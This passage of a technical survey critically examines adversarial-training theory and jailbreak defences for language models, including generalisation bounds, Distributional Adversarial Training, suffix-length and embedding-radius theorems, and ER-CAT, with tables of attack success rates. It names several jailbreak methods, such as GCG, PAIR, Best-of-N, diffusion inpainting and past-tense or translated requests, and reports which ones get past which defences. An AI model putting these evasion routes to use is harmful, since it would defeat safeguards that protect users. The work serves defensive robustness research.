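Reweighting gives some training prompts more influence but cannot add prompts that the developer never collected, which make up most of what a deployed model receives. The model has to generalise to these from its training prompts, and solving the min–max objective does not ensure that it will.

### What an exact solution would leave open

Write R_emp for the empirical robust risk and R_pop for the population robust risk. Let A be the average loss on the inputs that an attack search finds around the training examples. Then:

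R_pop = A + (R_emp − A) + (R_pop − R_emp)

The first bracket is the error from an inexact search. Solving the inner maximisation exactly would remove it, but the second bracket would remain. A model can have zero empirical robust risk because it refuses every prompt in the uncertainty sets of its training prompts, and still comply with every harmful prompt outside those sets.

Real networks do not memorise this crudely, but they can still be much less robust on new inputs than on training inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, their model classified 47% of new images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. Its accuracy on unaltered new images was about 87%, so the attack caused most of its errors on attacked new images. *Adversarial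 Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that later methods narrowed the gap to about 20 points, with 80% accuracy on attacked training images and 60% on attacked new ones.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that too little data can cause such a gap, whatever the algorithm. In their model, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The learner does not know θ, a vector of length √d. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because the linear classifier with weights w = yx gets at least 99% of new inputs right.

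Take d = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1. The margin of w on new inputs averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. An attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the margin by up to 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. That sum is about 40,700, compared with 10,000 if w contained no noise, so the attack can lower the margin by about 10,200, and the classifier fails on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging yx over three examples reduces the noise in w enough to bring the error under attack below 1%.

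In this model, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the dimension d as ε²√d, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding erases the attacker's change. Tokens are discrete too, so a defence could move each perturbed embedding to the nearest token's embedding. That would undo small embedding perturbations but would not stop an attacker who types different words.

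### Bounds for a whole family of models

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bound the gap by measuring how flexible a family of models is. Give each of n training examples a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs. The average of this best correlation is the family's Rademacher complexity. A family that can match random signs can also fit accidents in the training data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

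R_pop ≤ R_emp + 2·Rad + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where Rad is the complexity of the worst-case losses.

As in the earlier exact solution, an attacker who can move each coordinate of a linear classifier's input by ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coordinates of w. Because this amount is the same for every example, the random signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √n, and the attacker adds at most ε‖w‖₁/√n to the complexity. If w has a Euclidean length of at most W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, so the extra term can reach εW√(d/n). Yin and colleagues prove that this dependence on d is unavoidable for classifiers with bounded Euclidean length, though limiting ‖w‖₁ directly removes it.

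If a linear detector reads 100 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and learns from 1,600 prompts, then d = 409,600 and √(d/n) = 16. With W = 1 and ε = 0.03, about the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny, the adversary's term is 0.48. If the loss changes no faster than the margin, this term alone adds 0.96 to a bound on an error rate, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

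The bounds are much worse for deep networks. For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a constant times rε√(d/n), where r limits the product of the factors by which the layers can stretch a vector. If each of 32 layers can double a vector's length, r is over 4 billion. But the bound has to hold for every network in the family, including ones that training would never produce, so it does not show that a trained network has a large gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls the bounds of its time "too loose and vacuous in many settings".

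Counting the possible models gives a different kind of estimate of how many training examples are enough. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that if a finite family F of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, about log|F|/δ examples are enough to find a classifier with robust error at most δ by minimising the exact robust error on those examples. For models with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, log|F| is at most 78 billion, so the formula gives about 780 billion labelled examples for a robust error of 10%, ignoring constants.

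Many proofs replace the exact worst-case loss with a surrogate that is never smaller, such as the upper bound from interval propagation. The surrogate loss on the training set plus a complexity term gives an upper bound on R_pop. But *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that this does not bound the gap between R_emp and R_pop, because the surrogate may be far above the true loss.

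### Bounds for transformers

He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, studied a one-layer transformer with softmax. Each prompt contains t solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved query, and the attacker may move the prompt's inputs by a total Euclidean distance of ε. Leaving out the Lipschitz constants and setting a tolerance parameter to 1, their bound on the complexity is

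√(D log t/(mt)) × 1/(1 − √(d/t) − ε/√t).

Here m is the number of training prompts, D is the number of parameters in the analysis, and d is the dimension of each regression input. The bound holds only if ε is below √t − √d. The bound gets smaller with longer prompts and larger with stronger attacks.

In their simulations, m was 309, d was 5 and D was about 1.05 million. For t = 20 and ε = 0.02, the expression comes to about 46. A model that always predicts zero has an average loss of 1 on this task, so a bound of 46 is uninformative. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 64 million training prompts for a one-layer model.

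The proof also contains a faulty step. He and Xing replace the worst-case loss with a larger surrogate and infer that the surrogate's complexity must be larger too. This does not follow, because a family containing only the constant loss 1 has zero complexity, even though 1 is at least as large as every loss between 0 and 1. Their measurements do not depend on this step. The gap on attacked prompts shrank as prompts got longer, grew with the strength of the attack, and was larger in models that learned their own encoding of word positions.

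*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) proves a faster rate, with excess risk falling in proportion to 1/n, and covers transformers with several layers, though its analysis does not include an adversary. Theorems about linear self-attention models do include one, but those models are even simpler.

A developer who has already trained a model can avoid the complexity term by testing on prompts held back from training. With 1,000 such prompts and losses between 0 and 1, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.05 at 99% confidence, whatever the model's size. The developer still needs the exact worst-case loss on each test prompt, or a certified upper bound on it. Future prompts must also come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution.

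### When robust learning is impossible or too slow

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) asked whether an algorithm could learn robustly without assumptions about the data. Their inputs are strings of bits, and the attacker can flip one bit. A prediction is wrong if it differs from the true label of the altered string.

Suppose the true rule is either "the label is the first bit" or "the label is the second bit", and the two bits are always equal in the data. Every example fits both rules, so the learner cannot work out which is true, however many examples it sees. If an attacker flips one of the bits, the rules disagree. Whatever the learner predicts, its robust error is at least one half under one of the rules, although both rules label unaltered data perfectly. A safety detector has the same problem when two signs of harm always occur together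 in its training prompts.

Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every non-trivial family of rules. No algorithm can learn such a family robustly, for all distributions, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. The definition of an error matters here because the min–max objective requires the model to keep the original label, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) cites a positive result from 2019 for that definition. That result requires a learner that is allowed to choose a predictor from outside the family.

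Assumptions about the data help to a limited extent. For example, simple rules such as "flag the text if every word on a hidden list is present" are robustly learnable when all strings of n bits are equally likely and the attacker can flip about log n bits. If the number of bits the attacker can flip grows faster than log n, polynomially many examples are no longer enough.

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a linear classifier learns easily when there is no attacker. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. But no efficient algorithm can find it by estimating averages over the data, which is how gradient descent and most other learning methods work. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened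 the result using a standard cryptographic assumption.

The researchers built these tasks to be hard, and recognising harmful requests may be much easier. But the proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every task and distribution, so a guarantee for language models has to use something specific about language.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues try to get closer to the distribution of real prompts. Attackers can succeed by putting a request in the past tense or translating it, without tailoring it to a particular model. They argue that this works because adversarial training has concentrated on the search around each training prompt and neglected which prompts are in the training set.

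Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it cannot easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so a developer can fix the answer and let the model fill in the prompt. DAT works as follows:

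1. Take harmful answers from the training part of HarmBench, one for each harmful behaviour.
2. For each behaviour, sample 1,000 prompts with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model.
3. Run these prompts on the model that needs protection, have a judge score the replies for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in all.
4. Apply CAT to these prompts, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers to ordinary prompts.

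The tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and three others. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, direct sampling draws 1,000 replies to the unaltered request, and inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The baselines included circuit breakers, which redirect a model's internal representations of harmful content towards refusal. XSTest measures how often a model complies with harmless requests that sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

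| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
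| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

DAT has by far the lowest share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. On Llama-3-8B, it reduces usefulness no more than CAT does, although both models comply with far fewer harmless requests than the original. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT complies with fewer harmless requests than CAT, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, falls from 61.9% to 58.4%. The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest data, so their high XSTest score is not comparable.

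Nearly all of DAT's lead comes from the inpainting attack. On Llama-3-8B, the other four attacks together broke between 8% and 18% of requests after DAT and between 13% and 17% after CAT, so they don't show that either method is better. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same four broke at most 8% after DAT and at least 14% after CAT, but at most 7% after MixAT. The inpainting attack generates its prompts with the technique that supplied DAT's training data, so this test favours DAT.

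### The 2Mε theorem

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let R_diff be the average worst-case loss when prompts come from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

Here ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for the same answer, averaged over harmful answers. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. The bound holds because turning one distribution into another at distance ε means moving a share ε of the probability, and each unit moved can change the average loss by at most 2M.

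For a loss between 0 and 1, M is 1, so at ε = 0.5 the theorem allows the two averages to differ by 1. They can never differ by more than that, so the bound is uninformative when ε is 0.5 or higher. Replacing 2M with the range of the loss would tighten the bound to ε. CAT's loss is unbounded, so a developer would have to clip it to use either bound.

Hu and colleagues do not measure ε, and for text it could easily be large. Suppose a prompt involves 50 independent choices between two wordings, and real users pick the first wording 50% of the time while the generator picks it 60% of the time. The generated prompts would look natural, but ε would be just over 0.5. If a fifth of real prompts were translated and the generator never produced translated prompts, that alone would make ε at least 0.2.

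The theorem also concerns unfiltered prompts, while DAT trains on the top 16 of every 1,000. The kept prompts come from a region that holds about 1.6% of the generator's probability, so the total variation distance between their distribution and the generator's is about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Even if the generator matched the distribution of real prompts perfectly, the training prompts would be almost as far from real ones as possible. A one-sided bound would still hold if the filter kept the prompts with the highest worst-case loss for the trained model, because their average loss would be at least R_diff. But the filter runs before training and scores replies to unperturbed prompts, so it may not keep those prompts.

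In the main text, R_pop is an average over all prompts and answers, while ε is an average over harmful answers only, so the stated result does not follow. The appendix corrects this by redefining R_pop over harmful answers. The corrected theorem still assumes an unlimited supply of answers and prompts. Training uses a fixed list of behaviours with 16 prompts each, which creates a new generalisation gap between the training average and R_diff. A developer can easily generate more prompts, but collecting a representative set of harmful answers is harder.

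The experiments use an infinite perturbation radius, which also makes the theorem irrelevant to the choice of prompts. The attacker can turn a prompt's embeddings into any other sequence of the same length, so the exact worst-case loss depends on the answer and the prompt's length, but not on its wording. A generator of cake recipes would have the same R_diff as a generator of realistic jailbreaks of equal length. Realistic prompts presumably help because the actual search takes only 20 or 40 steps, so its starting point matters.

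### What the measured gains support

The measurements do not depend on the theorem. Training on diffusion prompts without CAT reduced inpainting's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 98% to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time. CAT alone showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the choice of training prompts and the search around them protect against different attacks, and that a developer needs both.

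Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also helped, cutting inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. (The DAT model in the table, at 32%, was somewhat more willing to answer harmless requests.) Hu and colleagues present this drop as evidence for their theorem, but extra samples from the same generator leave ε unchanged. The result instead supports the simpler claim that wider coverage of the training data narrows the gap.

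When the researchers trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the model resisted inpainting on 39% of requests, compared with 78%. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the effective prompts represent real harmful prompts. But the filter scores prompts on the same model they will train, so it may equally be selecting for that model's particular weaknesses.

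The defence is still only empirical, so a stronger attack could raise the attack success rates. The tests of DAT also left out past-tense and translated requests, although failures on these two kinds of request motivated DAT.

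## Theorems about simplified transformers

The previous section's bounds for real networks were too large to be informative, partly because they had to hold for every network in a family. Theorists can avoid this by studying a transformer so simple that its training can be solved exactly. They then argue that language models behave similarly. Such work has led to claims that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against long ones, that perturbing embeddings provably protects against attacks on text, and that larger models are safer.

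### Learning regression from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Theorists often study it on linear regression. Each prompt uses a new random vector w. The prompt contains N solved examples, each an input vector xᵢ with its label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by an unsolved query x_q. The model has to infer w from the examples to give the correct answer, w·x_q.

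A linear self-attention model is a one-layer transformer without softmax. With a suitable starting point for training, its prediction has the form

ŷ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · A x_q),

where the matrix A combines the trained parameters. The model averages the labels, weighting each one by the similarity between its example and the query. If the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the average of yᵢxᵢ in a long prompt is close to w, so setting A to the identity matrix gives nearly the right answer.

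Suppose the inputs are single numbers, A = 1 and w = 3. A prompt gives the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3) and asks about the input 2. The average of yᵢxᵢ is 3, so the model correctly answers 6. An attacker then changes the second input from −1 to 0 and leaves its label at −3. The average falls to 1.5 and the answer to 3. With A = ½, the same attack would lower the answer by only 1.5, but the answer would already have been 3 instead of 6 before the attack. Reducing A therefore makes the model less sensitive to both the attack and the honest examples.

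In the min–max version of the task, the attacker moves some of the inputs, each by a limited distance, to maximise the squared error. Training minimises the average of these worst errors, and the robust risk is half that average.

### How the parts match a language model

Fu, Ding and colleagues (*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, 2025) and Fu and Wang argue that each part of this model resembles a part of a language model under attack. Some of these resemblances are much closer than others.

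| Regression model | Language model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector xᵢ | Token, written as a vector with a single 1 | Fair, though the theorems assume independent Gaussian vectors |
| Label yᵢ | Next token | Poor, since yᵢ depends only on xᵢ and w |
| Perturbed examples at the end | Adversarial suffix | Fair in size, poor in position |
| Matrix that multiplies each input | Embedding matrix | Good, since looking up an embedding is the same operation |
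| Pushing the answer away from w·x_q | Obtaining a particular harmful answer | Poor |
| One linear layer trained on unlimited tasks | Many softmax layers, pretrained and then adapted on limited data | Poor |

The size of the perturbation is reasonably close to that of a token swap. Swapping one token for another moves its vector by √2, a little more than the vector's length of 1, and Fu and colleagues let the attacker move each input by a distance comparable to its typical length. But their model adds up its examples, so the order makes no difference, and the "suffix" could equally come at the start of the prompt. The attacker also does not change the labels. In a language model, each token is both an input and the label of the token before it, so changing a token changes both.

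The mismatch in goals is more serious. In regression the correct answer depends on the examples, so a model that ignores its prompt does badly. In safety training the correct response to every harmful prompt may be the same refusal, so a chatbot that ignored its prompt and always refused would be perfectly safe, though useless. Robustness in the regression model therefore includes some usefulness, unlike robustness to jailbreaks.

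Both papers defend the comparison by citing earlier experiments in which linear attention behaved much like softmax attention. They also acknowledge that their attacker only wants a wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak has a specific target.

### A bound on suffix length

Fu and colleagues asked how long the adversarial suffixes used in training need to be. In their model, the attacker appends M examples to N honest ones and moves each appended input by up to ε. M is M_train during training and M_test in the later attack. The weight vector w is a standard Gaussian, and the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussians with covariance Λ. The result has four steps:

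1. The worst perturbation depends on the parameters in a complicated way, so the researchers replace the worst-case loss with an upper bound that has a formula. They train on this surrogate loss.
2. They start with most parameters at zero and the rest small. Training in infinitely small steps for unlimited time then converges to A = (ΓΛ + ε²ψI)⁻¹Λ. Here Γ is close to Λ for long prompts, and ψ = M_train² Tr(Λ)/(N + M_train)², where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs.
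3. They put this A into the robust risk for an attack of length M_test, which gives an explicit upper bound.
4. They assume that both suffix lengths are at most proportional to N, that ε is proportional to √d, and that Λ is bounded. The bound simplifies to

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² M_test²/M_train⁴).

The last term is N²((√M_test)/M_train)⁴, so the bound does not grow with the length of the attack if M_train grows as fast as √M_test. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length proportional to M.

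However, the bound stays constant at a very large value. When M_train equals √M_test, the last term is still of order N². Reducing it to constant order requires M_train to be about √(N × M_test), which is at least as long as the attack whenever M_test is at most N. For example, with N = 100 and an attack of 25 examples, M_train would need to be about 50.

The explicit bound from the third step shows the same problem. Suppose N = 100, d = 20, Λ is the identity, ε = √20 and the attacker appends 100 examples.

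| M_train | Share of the correct answer given without an attack | Bound on robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | about 2,800 |
| 10 | 22% | 240 |
| 100 | 1% | 40.4 |

Training with ten perturbed examples lowers the bound by more than 90%. The middle column shows that it does this by making the model rely less and less on its prompt. However, the bound can never show that a trained model is better than one that always answers zero. A model that always answers zero has a robust risk of exactly 10, whatever the attacker does, while the bound contains the constant 2 Tr(Λ), which is 40 here.

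### Short suffixes in real models

Fu and colleagues also trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with suffixes six times as long. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. The experiments support the practical claim that training on fairly short suffixes helps against much longer ones.

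The results give less support to the square root. For each model and attack, the researchers calculated the correlation between ASR and √M_test/M_train over 48 combinations of lengths. With GCG, all five correlations were above 0.7, and Llama-3-8B's was 0.76. But the ratio falls as M_train rises, so any benefit from longer training suffixes produces a correlation. Over the same 48 combinations, the correlation would be 0.83 if ASR were proportional to 1/M_train and did not depend on M_test, and 0.96 if ASR were proportional to M_test/M_train, with no square root.

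A better test would compare cases on which the two rules disagree. Training with 5 tokens and attacking with 25 gives √M_test/M_train = 1, and so does training with 10 and attacking with 100, so the square-root rule predicts the same ASR in both cases. But M_test/M_train doubles from 5 to 10, so a rule without the square root predicts a higher ASR in the second case.

The trend was also less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B it was statistically significant only for GCG. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well. They also point out that training had cut ASR to nearly zero in most cases for two of the other attacks, which left little variation to explain.

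The theorem doesn't cover PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix. PAIR's attack success rate on Vicuna-7B was 84% before training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

### A bound that falls with the embedding radius

CAT perturbs embeddings but is meant to stop attacks on text. To explain how this could work, Fu and Wang add a trainable embedding matrix W to the regression model, so that each input xᵢ becomes Wxᵢ. The attacker moves every example's embedding by up to ε during training, and moves the last M raw inputs by up to ρ at test time. The embedding must have no more dimensions than the input, which holds for language models because their vocabularies have more tokens than their embeddings have dimensions.

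Their proof begins like the one for suffix length, with a surrogate loss and a formula for its solution:

A = Wᵀ(WΓΛWᵀ + Tr(Λ)ε²I)⁻¹WΛ.

They then divide the robust risk into four parts. One measures the size of the model's prediction, and another the effect of the attack on it. A third, Tr(Λ), is the average squared size of the correct answer. From these they subtract a term that measures how well the prediction agrees with the correct answer. Because this term is never negative, they can drop it and still have an upper bound. The result is

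robust risk ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

With W fixed, the bound falls as ε grows because the inverse in the formula for A shrinks towards zero, and so do A and every prediction. In the limit, the predictions no longer depend on the examples, so an attacker cannot change them. Fu and Wang, however, take the falling bound as a clear explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the original input.

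The O(1) term limits what the bound can establish. In the proof, this term equals Tr(Λ), which is twice the robust risk of a model that always answers zero, and the bound stays above that value however large ε is. The proof drops the agreement term, which is the only part of the calculation that rewards correct answers.

### The true risk can rise

The simplest case shows that the bound and the true risk can move in opposite directions. When the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, W = 1 and the prompt is very long, the model predicts a fraction A = 1/(1 + ε²) of the correct answer. An attacker who moves half of the inputs by up to 1 can shift the prediction by about 0.4A times the correct answer, so the robust risk is ½(1 − A + 0.4A)².

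| Training radius ε | Share of the correct answer given | Risk without an attack | True robust risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the constants from the proof with one correction. The attacker controls M perturbations, and each is multiplied by one of M labels, so the attack term should contain M²ρ²/N² instead of Mρ²/N². The correction does not affect how the bound depends on ε.

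Training against a larger radius makes this model less robust, even though the bound falls each time. The exception is when the attacker can shift the prediction by more than the size of the correct answer. A larger radius then lowers the true risk, but only towards 0.5, the risk of a model that always answers zero. With more input dimensions, partial shrinkage can give a lower risk than either no shrinkage or shrinkage to zero for some attack strengths, but the bound does not identify which.

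The argument also depends on holding W fixed, but training changes W along with the model's other parameters. The proof treats one term of the surrogate loss as a constant even though that term depends on W. In the single-number case, the lowest surrogate loss for a given W is 2 − 2W²/(W² + ε²), which keeps falling as W grows, so no finite W is optimal. A model with W = 10 and ε = 10 gives half of the correct answer, as does one with W = 1 and ε = 1. Training can therefore cancel a larger radius by lengthening the embeddings.

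### Usefulness after CAT

If CAT works partly by making a model respond less to its prompt, it should also make the model less useful. Fu and Wang's measurements are consistent with this. CAT lowered the win rate of all six models they trained, by 14 points (Qwen2.5-7B) to 75 points (Mistral-7B).

Fu and Wang used ε = 0.05 throughout, so these losses cannot show what a larger radius would do and do not confirm the theory. Other settings clearly affect the win rate. Changing the cut-offs on the safety terms lowered Vicuna-7B's win rate after CAT from 36.7% to 23.6% and raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 45.7% to 52.5%.

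Some evidence also counts against a simple link between radius and usefulness. Hu and colleagues used an infinite radius with Llama-3-8B, and it kept its MMLU score. At that radius, the regression model's output would not depend on its prompt at all. However, the regression model has no counterpart to their short search or to their penalty for changing ordinary answers.

### ER-CAT, a method suggested by the bound

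The singular values in the bound led Fu and Wang to a new training method, Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT). It adds the following term to CAT's loss:

β × Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the embedding matrix. Minimising this term brings large and small singular values closer together. Suppose there are two singular values, 4 and 1, and ε = 1. The fraction in the bound is then 257/2 = 128.5. If both values were 2.5, it would be 1.95. But if both were zero, which would erase the prompt, it would also be zero. The bound therefore favours even singular values over uneven ones, and favours an empty embedding most of all.

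The comparison below averages ASR over the six attacks that Fu and Wang used. The win rates measure usefulness.

| Model | Average ASR, CAT → ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 10.9% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% → 5.8% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% → 5.7% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% → 9.0% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% → 2.5% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
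| Gemma-2B | 6.1% → 6.3% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna-7B far more useful but slightly less robust, and it more than halved Llama-2's average attack success rate (ASR) with little loss of usefulness. Fu and Wang cite these two models, along with Mistral and Qwen, as evidence of a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. However, ER-CAT made Llama-3.1-8B much less useful and no more robust overall, and it made almost no difference to Gemma-2B.

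Even the gains may not come from the new term. The CAT runs weighted the adversarial loss at 0.5, while the ER-CAT runs weighted it at 0.1. The lower weight alone could preserve usefulness, which is the main gain on Vicuna and Mistral. A run with a weight of 0.1 and β = 0 would separate the two changes.

If the regulariser were responsible, changing β should also have had a visible effect. Fu and Wang varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and found no steady trend. On Vicuna, GCG's ASR was 13.8% at β = 0.2, 30.0% at β = 0.6 and 16.2% at β = 1.0.

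They call the weak effect of β surprising and suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, is the reason. They think it compensates for changes in β because it normalises the size of its updates. This is possible, but AdamW normalises the combined gradient of all the loss terms, so it would cancel a change in β only for parameters whose gradient comes almost entirely from the regulariser. If that is true of the embedding matrix, any β in this range would have about the same effect, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the regulariser helps.

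### Model size and shifted tasks

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a different threat. Their attacker leaves the examples honest but changes which tasks the model receives, by moving the distribution of weight vectors up to a Wasserstein distance ρ from the expected one. For a linear self-attention model with attention heads of dimension m, they state that

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N).

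They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows in proportion to √m, so a model with heads four times as wide could withstand twice the shift. They also conclude that the number of extra examples needed grows in proportion to ρ².

Zhang and colleagues begin the proof by arguing that the trained model performs ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They then bound how fast the model's loss changes with the task, and use Wasserstein duality to turn this into a bound on the worst-case risk. Finally, they control the remaining variation with a standard result about Gaussian variables.

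The second step introduces the dependence on m as an assumption. The lemma that bounds the model's sensitivity does not contain m, and the factor √(d/m) appears later, under the proof's "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". This dependence also conflicts with the first step. If models of every width perform the same ridge regression, they give the same predictions and are equally robust.

The first step is doubtful too. Ridge regression adjusts to the scale of the inputs in each prompt, whereas the trained model in the two papers above applies the same matrix A to every prompt. Suppose every input in a prompt is 2 and w = 3, so every label is 6. Ridge regression with a small penalty estimates w as about 3. The linear self-attention model with A = 1 averages yᵢxᵢ and estimates w as 12.

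Even if the bound is correct, neither scaling law follows from it. The term ρ²/√N does not contain m, so it limits the tolerable shift no matter how wide the heads are. With 16 examples, C₂ = ½ (the paper's value) and an allowed increase in risk of 1, the bound allows a shift of at most about 2.8. To keep that term constant as ρ grows, N would also have to grow as ρ⁴, not ρ². Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This kind of check can show that conclusions follow from the formal premises, but not that the premises describe a trained transformer.

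In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. Because the shift depended on m, the simulations must have departed from exact ridge regression somewhere, so this result cannot support both parts of the theory.

### Flipped labels in 21 pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a few messages labelled safe or unsafe, and the attacker flipped some of the labels. The "safe radius" was the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. The theorem covers a different kind of shift from label flipping, and the researchers call the experiment a "qualitative stress test".

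| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Head dimension | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | 128 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3B | 128 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 128 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

These models have only two different head dimensions among them, which is too few to test a square-root law. The largest model also did worse than the 3B model, and with eight examples it did worse than the 1.5B model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3B model's lead to its greater depth, with 36 layers compared with 28. But in the Cerebras-GPT family, a 24-layer model had a radius of 0.20, while a smaller 12-layer model with the same head dimension had a radius of 0.30. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model had a radius of 0.22 and the 1.4B model 0.31.

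All the BLOOM and OPT models had radii near zero. The researchers conclude that a model must be able to learn from examples before it can be robust. This may be true, but the measure guarantees radii near zero for these models, because their accuracy was already below 70% before the attacker flipped any labels.

The highest scores are also suspect, because a model that learns the task from its prompt should learn the reverse of the correct rule when an attacker flips 60% of the labels. A model that still gets 70% right must be relying on what it had learned about safe and unsafe messages before the prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain a high score on a separate sentiment task in the same way, and call it "pseudo-robustness". By that reasoning, the 3B model, with its radius of 0.60, mostly disregards the labels in its prompt.

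### Uses of a simplified model

A solvable model can show that a mechanism is possible. In the regression model, perturbing embeddings during training changes how the model responds to altered inputs, and the formula for A shows exactly how. Determining whether the same mechanism operates in language models requires measurements on those models.

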